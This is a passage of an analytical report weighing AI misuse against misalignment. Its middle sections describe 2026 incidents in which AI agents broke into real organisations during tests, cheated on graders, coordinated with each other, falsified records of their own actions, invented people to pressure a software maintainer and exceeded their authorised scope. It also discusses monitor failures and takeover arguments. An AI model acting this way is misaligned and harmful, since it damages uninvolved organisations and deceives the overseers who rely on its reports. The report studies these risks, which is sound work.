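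These estimates come from tests, and practical abilities may spread more slowly. An open-weight developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with small models by filtering out text about dangerous biology. The models did worse on questions about biological threats but kept their other abilities, even after the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, so filtering would do little to stop a person who already has the right documents.

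Supporters of open-weight models have good reasons. Independent researchers can examine a model in ways a company might not allow. A hospital can look for weaknesses in its network without sending confidential data to anyone, and defenders can do the same in countries where American companies offer no service. Open models also prevent a few companies or governments from deciding who may use a powerful technology. Many supporters also doubt the danger, and can cite the Active Site trial, in which AI gave novices no clear overall advantage in the laboratory.

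Critics reply that most of these benefits don't require releasing the most dangerous abilities. A hospital needs a model that can find flaws in its software, but it rarely needs one that can help with virology. Critics also stress that a release is permanent.

The critics have the stronger argument in biology, because few defenders need the riskiest knowledge and a mistake could kill millions. Their argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Restrictions work only if enough developers adopt them. ChinaTalk notes that China's AI industry relies more on open models, so an American rule alone wouldn't keep open models away from attackers.

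### The balance of attack and defence

The months before an open-weight model catches up help a software company much more than a health service. In the Microsoft study, the makers of the screening software wrote and delivered their fixes before the paper appeared. One engineer can write a fix that works on millions of computers. If the fix causes problems, the company can send out another the next day.

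Immunity doesn't spread from person to person as a virus does. Scientists have to develop a vaccine and test it on volunteers, factories have to make enough doses, and nurses have to give them to one person at a time. Each body then takes weeks to respond. The first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine was approved about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. By then about 1.5 million people had died, according to official counts. Some governments want to cut the wait to 100 days, but if infections doubled every week, one case would become about 20,000 in that time.

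Software defenders can also waste their advantage by not installing fixes promptly. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a fix for one of the flaws the attack would exploit, but many organisations didn't install it in time. Some can't update easily, because their equipment is old or has to run without interruption. A power company may therefore stay exposed long after its software supplier has released a fix.

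AI helps defenders most when they can act before an attacker does. A software company has the complete code and can have a model search every new version for flaws before selling it. An attacker often has to work without the code and may find that the most useful flaws have already been fixed. Over time this could favour defence, if companies fix the flaws the models find. The transition is more dangerous because old software contains many flaws and an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed.

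Biologists can also use AI for defence. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that help detect a dangerous agent by capturing it, and others that bind to viruses and could become treatments. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Earlier detection could save weeks, but even a better-designed treatment would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

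The best biological defences may be those in place before anyone knows what the threat is. Gronvall considers DNA screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. Good masks and cleaner indoor air would also reduce the spread of an airborne virus, no matter how an attacker had designed it.

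## Unauthorised actions by AI systems themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. This differs from the cases involving hackers, spies and thieves whom AI companies banned, all of whom had chosen to attack someone.

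### The Hugging Face break-in

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI started a test that launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

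Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. These agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the codes, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

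The way these agents cheated on a test is worrying, even if the cheating itself sounds fairly harmless. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, which human overseers depend on, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications.

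The vast majority of agents active on the main message board on the afternoon of 11 July took part in the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were only 3.5% of them, but that low share probably reflects a lack of opportunity, because most agents never found the others' messages.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier warning signs. OpenAI's agents had also hacked parts of the company's internal systems to cheat on tests or gain "greater freedom of movement", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026).

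METR did not examine the part of the incident that bears most directly on whether the agents were seeking power. OpenAI set the period for the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigators also relied heavily on AI, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

### Breaches in Anthropic's tests

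OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model compromised a third organisation but stopped once it recognised that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed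 the attacks.

Anthropic first said these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think nothing around them was real. It has since changed its mind, and now says that the models misread evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task.

The company reached this view partly by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original attack, with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the rest of the attack, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when rerun.

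By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, so some cases could have been missed. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

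### What AISI found

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
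|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models may be smaller than it looks, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no harm from the attempt. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but admitted that several cases had come close to succeeding.

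Some agents' instructions wrongly led them to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. This can't be the full explanation, because other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. OpenAI says the instructions named several systems as off limits, but they didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

Rule-breaking on a smaller scale seems to be common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat in at least some cyber tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counted any action that was prohibited or outside the task's scope, so these figures include behaviour much milder than attacking a stranger.

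### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

AISI's next test was fully simulated, so no one outside it could be harmed. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again without cyber safeguards, attacked software that other people would install, though nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

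This seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations like those OpenAI tested but not in AISI's simulation.

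Astra is also a better hacker, and AISI's figures count only completed attacks. If both models tried to attack in 30% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, the results would be almost the same as AISI's. Astra would then be more dangerous but no more willing to break the rules.

On 28 September, the day AISI published its result, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision suggests OpenAI takes such behaviour seriously enough to give up a product launch. It also suggests the company cannot count on improvements in one model carrying over to the next.

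### Cases since October

In October, a research company called Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents another impossible task. The agents had to find official answers to non-existent maths problems, supposedly from a benchmark owned by Epoch AI, and were repeatedly told never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, they probed Epoch's live website for administrators' login details and private records, and posed as Epoch staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

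On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but it isn't sure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

In August, AISI had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Some later reports come from ordinary use, though the behaviour in them is much milder. Meta's agent Muse read an employee's private Signal messages. At the security company NewCore, two Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts, but failed. One bot's owner had told it four times not to act on its own, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta called its cases isolated. NewCore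 sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from the publicity.

Counts of incidents are hard to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Attention to the Hugging Face break-in could account for the rise. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but a number that large probably includes many that did no damage.

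### Misalignment, poor containment or too much zeal

Some security specialists blame much of the problem on poor containment. An employee of the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that instructions can't compensate for weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if its tests had been properly isolated. A dozen US states are suing OpenAI over its alleged lack of safety measures, and California's complaint cites the Hugging Face break-in.

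Better containment would have prevented much of the harm, but the lack of it explains only how the agents reached other people's systems, not why they attacked them. One explanation is that they were too eager to finish their tasks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things". The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The impossible tasks fit this explanation, since an agent that keeps trying after every permitted method has failed will eventually try a forbidden one.

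Excessive zeal is still misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, because the cause lies in the system or its training. If the agents had merely been misinformed, the incidents would count as mistakes under the same definition. Anthropic at first thought roughly that the agents had been misinformed, but its own experiments undermined this interpretation. OpenAI also concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

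It is harder to tell whether these systems are on the way to pursuing long-term aims of their own. None of the 2026 cases shows an AI system seeking lasting power. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that Claude had a goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and tamper with records, but METR concluded that they did so to pass the test.

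The closest evidence of AI agents seeking power is the hacking of OpenAI's own systems, which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes as agents taking control of a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. Researchers also reported in December 2025 that an Alibaba agent called ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Computers and money are useful for almost any task, so an agent could seek them temporarily without seeking power for its own sake. But more capable agents with more ambitious tasks are a concern for the same reason, because lasting control over people could be useful too.

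One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. These cases can't confirm that prediction about future systems, but they show that agents can break rules together, for long periods and against real targets.

Every judgement about models' motives depends heavily on the reasoning they write out as they work, which may not reflect why they act as they do. Anthropic now regrets using only what Claude had written to make strong claims about what it believed.

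### How developers rate the risk

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and rates the risk from misalignment in the model as "low". Such a rating typically rests on tests of the model's behaviour, attempts to interpret its internal workings, and confidence that monitoring would catch serious problems. Like "cannot rule out", "low" could cover very different probabilities.

The July incidents are a reason for caution about all three kinds of evidence. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. Its interpretability work on the incident gave only weak indications of what was happening inside the model. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the attack because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

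Some evidence suggests improvement. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so how they would act on the real internet is uncertain.

Released products also have protections that the tests had removed. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. These protections make similar attacks by public products less likely, but they are less reassuring about unreleased models inside the companies, where the largest break-in started.

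OpenAI bases its claim about Astra on a new set of alignment tests and on a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming agent. Testing on many tasks helps estimate how often a model breaks rules in familiar work, but it is much less useful for assessing dangerous situations that the tasks don't include. In July, OpenAI had already paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered.

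### The harm so far

Misuse has done much more detected damage than unauthorised actions by AI systems. The agents at Hugging Face ran code on dozens of servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The misuse cases Anthropic reported included the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records and of login tokens for more than 40 companies. Nobody has reported a death from any of the unauthorised actions.

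The comparison is a poor guide to future harm, though. Criminals and spies choose valuable targets and keep what they steal, while most of these agents were only trying to pass a test. An agent with the same skills and a different task could do more damage. But developers removed safeguards for many of the tests, so released products may behave this way less often than the incidents suggest. Both totals are incomplete because the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not known about their break-ins, and companies miss an unknown share of misuse.

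Amodei, who heads a company that builds AI agents, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought it could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, at least 20 times the White House's estimate for NotPetya. No incident has come near that scale. Some people suspected AI when outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase in November, but the investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

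No public evidence shows an AI agent starting a biological attack on its own. An agent would need people or an automated laboratory to do the physical work. The agent in AISI's test tried to get help from strangers by inventing identities, but it failed to persuade a maintainer to accept a piece of code. Persuading a laboratory to make a pathogen should be much harder if its staff check orders.

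## Expert surveys, forecasts and official judgements

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, through misuse or misalignment, so anyone comparing the two at that scale has to rely on judgement. Researchers have collected experts' judgements as probabilities, while officials and company heads have mostly given theirs in words.

### 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The experts answered anonymously in September 2025, then read one another's reasons and could revise their answers in October and November. This procedure, the Delphi method, helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding.

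Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely a risk was to cause each one over the next five years. Putting 20 points on the highest level meant a 20% chance that the risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The experts answered for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take sensible, cost-effective measures.

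Press reports have given a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and another 12% from AI-enabled weapons if the pragmatic measures are in place, and about 21% for each under business as usual.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
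| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 17% for misalignment is the 9% estimate plus the eight points by which Saeri and colleagues say the mitigations reduced it.

Only the "weapons and cyberattacks" category is purely about misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident causes it. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could belong in either category. CFO Dive merged the two dangers and reported a 10% chance of catastrophe from "rogue or weaponized" AI.

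The most direct comparison is therefore between weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%, and misalignment, at 17%. With mitigations, the estimates are 12% and 9%. The misuse estimate is slightly higher in both cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the 21% estimate runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. This comparison leaves out the study's two other misuse categories, one for fraud and one for disinformation and surveillance, as well as some of the danger from misalignment, which falls under "dangerous capabilities".

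The two estimates also come from different groups, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Weapons and cyberattacks had 84 raters, and misalignment had 125. If people tend to study the risks that worry them most, both estimates may be too high, and the gap between them may partly reflect who works in each field.

Another question in the study avoids this problem because all the experts could answer it. They chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%, and misalignment was not in the top five. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. This is the best survey evidence that experts worry more about misuse than misalignment over the next few years, though nearly three quarters of them left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

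The study is much less useful for deciding where effort would do the most good. With mitigations, the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by nine percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by eight for misalignment, so they apparently expected similar benefits. But they didn't assess particular measures, and each may have imagined different ones.

### What counts as a catastrophe

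Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that might kill millions of people. The study itself defines a catastrophe more broadly, as any of more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, several countries without power or a global loss of privacy.

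Cyberattacks could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone, since ten as costly as NotPetya would be enough. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The experts could have been thinking of deaths, money or something else, so their answers don't mean there is a 21% chance that an AI-assisted attack will kill a million people. Their answers on misalignment are ambiguous in the same way, since a swarm of agents like the one Amodei fears could also do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without killing anyone.

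"Weapons and cyberattacks" also covers much more than terrorism. It includes lone attackers with ordinary chatbots and governments building autonomous weapons. An expert who expected a terrible war between states would give this category a high probability, even if they thought AI bioterrorism was very unlikely.

The researchers warned against combining the estimates into one overall figure, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be at least 85%. But a single event, such as a cyberattack made possible by a reckless race between companies, could count under several risks. If the categories overlapped completely, the overall chance could be as low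 as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any one risk.

The experts finished answering in November 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. They might now give higher figures for both misuse and misalignment, but nobody appears to have surveyed them again.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people happening in 2028.

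The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to about 0.4% if developers also strengthened their safeguards and governments required DNA screening, which suggests the experts thought these measures could remove most of the added risk.

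An AI model had already beaten virologists on that test, though most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. If the other conditions were also met, the experts' answers would imply a risk of about 1.5% a year unless the protections improved.

Later forecasts don't show such a rise. When Parry and colleagues asked a different panel a very similar question, its median estimate for 2028 fell slightly after the Active Site trial. The panels differed, so this isn't a true update, but it suggests that forecasters worry less about high scores on a knowledge test once they have seen how people perform in a laboratory.

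These estimates are only roughly comparable with those of Saeri and colleagues. A 1.5% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic comes to about 7% over five years, a third of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. That category covers costly cyberattacks and wars as well as epidemics like this, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. But using the 21% as an estimate of the danger from bioterrorism would probably overstate what experts believe.

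In Righetti's model of attacks by individuals and small groups, more capable AI raises the risk by a similar factor. He also worked on the Williams study, so the two results are less independent than they look. Neither study covered misalignment.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates of extreme events depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. The median biorisk expert gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave them a 0.01% chance. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.8%.

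Experts predicted more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. Someone who knows how weapons programmes have failed may have good reasons to expect smaller attacks more often than huge ones.

The tournament's results also suggest that the ranking depends on how severe a disaster must be to count. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, three times the biorisk experts' figure for engineered pathogens. In their own survey, where the threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, weapons and cyberattacks ranked above misalignment. The comparison is loose because an engineered pathogen needn't involve AI, and AI could contribute to extinction through misuse. Still, people who worry mainly about extinction may reasonably rank the dangers differently from people who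 worry about the next major attack.

Averages can also hide disagreement. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean before the event was 50.5%. The people who chose to attend were probably more worried than most AI researchers, although the later date and different wording may also have raised the figure.

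Both problems affect the survey by Saeri and colleagues. It reports means, so a few very worried experts could have raised its figures considerably. Some experts also volunteered, and people who are worried about AI may be more willing to complete three rounds of questions about its dangers. The researchers acknowledge this and say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That isn't very reassuring, since estimates of 3% and 21% are also within an order of magnitude of each other.

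Individual estimates vary even more. Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, wrote in November 2026 that without a substantial slowdown in AI development, the chance that humanity would be destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 was similar to a coin toss (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). Saeri and colleagues say that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI disaster killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Jurkovic had much newer evidence, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

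It will be hard to tell who is right, because a decade without a major human-caused epidemic would be only slight evidence for the lower estimate. The chance of such a decade is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%. Superforecasters have good records on questions resolved within months or a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting events that have never happened.

Surveys are more useful for finding out how worried researchers are than which risk worries them most. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. They could hold that view because of misuse, misalignment or both.

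### The international report and the company heads' letter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is the closest thing to a collective scientific judgement, but it doesn't name either misuse or loss of control as the main danger. It treats AI help with biological weapons as a present concern, noting that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. On loss of control, it says that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

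This supports the view that misuse is the more immediate danger. However, the report came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident wouldn't count as loss of control under the report's definition, because OpenAI could still stop the agents, but the agents showed some of the abilities the report tracked.

The AI company heads who signed the June 2026 letter supporting mandatory DNA screening evidently take biological misuse seriously, but their signatures aren't evidence that they consider it worse than misalignment. The law they called for would mainly bind DNA suppliers, so it would place little burden on AI companies. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't specify whether people or AI systems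 would be responsible.

### MI5's warning

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that among misuses of AI he would "attach greatest weight" to bioweapons, although the danger was "not yet realised". LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he was concerned that unskilled attackers might gain dangerous knowledge if safeguards fail, and that AI might generate pathogens nobody has seen before.

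McCallum ranked bioweapons above other kinds of misuse, such as propaganda and cyberattacks, but he didn't rank misuse above misalignment. In the same speech, he said that people had never faced an actor able to out-think them, and that the alignment problem deserved serious attention, including from MI5. A year earlier, he had announced that MI5 was looking at AI systems that might evade human control, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025).

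McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He gave no figures, and he described the biological danger as a possibility. MI5 may know of plots that it can't discuss, but outsiders can't check how much secret evidence supports his judgement.

MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to produce assessments that "separate the bluster from the realities", in McCallum's words (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*). According to elbalad.news' *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the centre will help Britain decide which AI threats to prioritise, while the government decides how to respond. The centre could eventually compare misuse with misalignment, which McCallum's speech did not do.

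### Terrorists or state programmes?

Filippa Lentzos, an expert on science and international security at King's College London, is more worried about organisations and states that already have experienced scientists and secure laboratories. She says AI strengthens their expertise but doesn't remove the need for it, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*.

playtech.ro's *AI ar putea schimba regulile jocului în dezvoltarea armelor biologice* gives two examples that help explain the difference between her concern and McCallum's. Scientists have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which takes the kind of laboratory and training Lentzos has in mind. In 2025 Indian authorities investigated an alleged bioterrorism plot in which the suspects had reportedly used AI tools to look for information about a toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

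Richard Moulange, who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, also thinks the field has concentrated too much on novices. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he argues that the real danger comes from "mid-tier actors", though he is also deeply concerned about state programmes.

Trials and company reports give Lentzos and Moulange some support. Novices gained no clear overall advantage from AI in the laboratory, and the biological cases Anthropic detected all involved working scientists. But a state programme that can use AI well may still not want to release a weapon. Lentzos's argument is strongest when applied to who could benefit from AI today, while McCallum is concerned about what would happen if much less skilled people could benefit too.

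The disagreement matters for safeguards because filters that stop novices from getting basic help may do little to slow a state laboratory, whose scientists already know the basics and can use an open-weight model instead.

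## The case for and against treating misuse as the main risk

The case for ranking misuse first rests on four claims. AI could be useful to an attacker without being capable enough to overpower humanity on its own. Some people already want to kill on a huge scale. Only one of them has to succeed. And a model that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to commit murder.

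Few prominent authors seem to say outright that misuse is worse than misalignment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, come close in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss and are more concerned about people who use AI for their own ends, including terrorism and cyberwarfare. But they rank slower harms, such as growing inequality and the decline of democracy, above both. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives several reasons to fear misuse but denies that he is ranking it first. He thinks the danger comes from the power that superhuman AI would provide, whether people or machines use it.

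### Testing the four claims

The easiest claim to defend today is that misuse requires less capable AI than a takeover does. A human attacker already has a goal, money and the ability to act in the physical world, so AI only has to supply what the attacker lacks. An AI trying to take over the world would have to do far more, with people trying to stop it. Hackers and weapons builders already get useful help from models that aren't capable of a takeover. But a fair comparison should involve disasters of similar size. A model that could guide a lone attacker through killing a million people would be far more capable than one that helps a gang steal passwords. It might arrive only a few years, or even months, before a model that is dangerous on its own.

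Some people also already have hostile intent, whereas no AI system has clearly sought lasting power. Nielsen points to a long history of people trying to end the world, many of them mentally ill and few competent. Aum Shinrikyo was more competent than most. At first it only predicted an apocalypse, but its leaders began trying to cause one after they failed to win political power in 1990. Nielsen fears that AI will give such groups the competence they usually lack.

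Amodei's argument about disturbed loners relies on the claim that one success is enough. If 1,000 people tried each year and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of at least one success a year would be about 10%. But the same arithmetic applies to AI systems. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, and copies with the same training may share a fault.

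The last claim is that an obedient AI would also obey malicious users. Matuschak writes in *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk* that an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist's values could create a horrific bioweapon. Friederich, whose work Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, defines a completely aligned system as one that tries to do whatever its operators want, so it would work towards malicious ends if they were malicious. One reply is that developers can align a model with everyone's interests instead of each user's, and train it to refuse harmful requests. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove that protection.

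### A disaster with nobody left to respond

Even a terrible attack would probably leave most people alive, and governments could treat the sick, hunt for the attackers and change the rules before anyone tried again. A misaligned AI system that had taken control could prevent all of that and would remain an opponent.

The usual reason to expect an AI system to seek control is instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that disempowering people would also stop them from interfering.

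Sharadin objects that total power may not serve most goals better than moderate power, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system far more capable than people could take control easily, and that more resources always help achieve a goal without limits, such as maximising pleasure. Others suspect that advanced AI will follow a jumble of learned habits instead of pursuing one goal. That might make it less single-minded, but the habits that worked in training could still include grabbing resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the argument is credible, but do not claim that anyone has established it.

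Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks the experience of the last few years makes a takeover less likely. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he says that today's models may cut corners on a task or pursue it too eagerly, but they generally don't pretend to do it while secretly working on something unrelated. If that remains true, developers can use one AI system to monitor another without fearing that they will conspire.

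He published this on 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The agents responsible partly fit his description, since they were trying to pass a test. But they also coordinated and falsified records, which makes it harder to share his confidence in AI monitors. A monitor may be less likely to collude than those agents were, because its task would differ from that of the system it watched.

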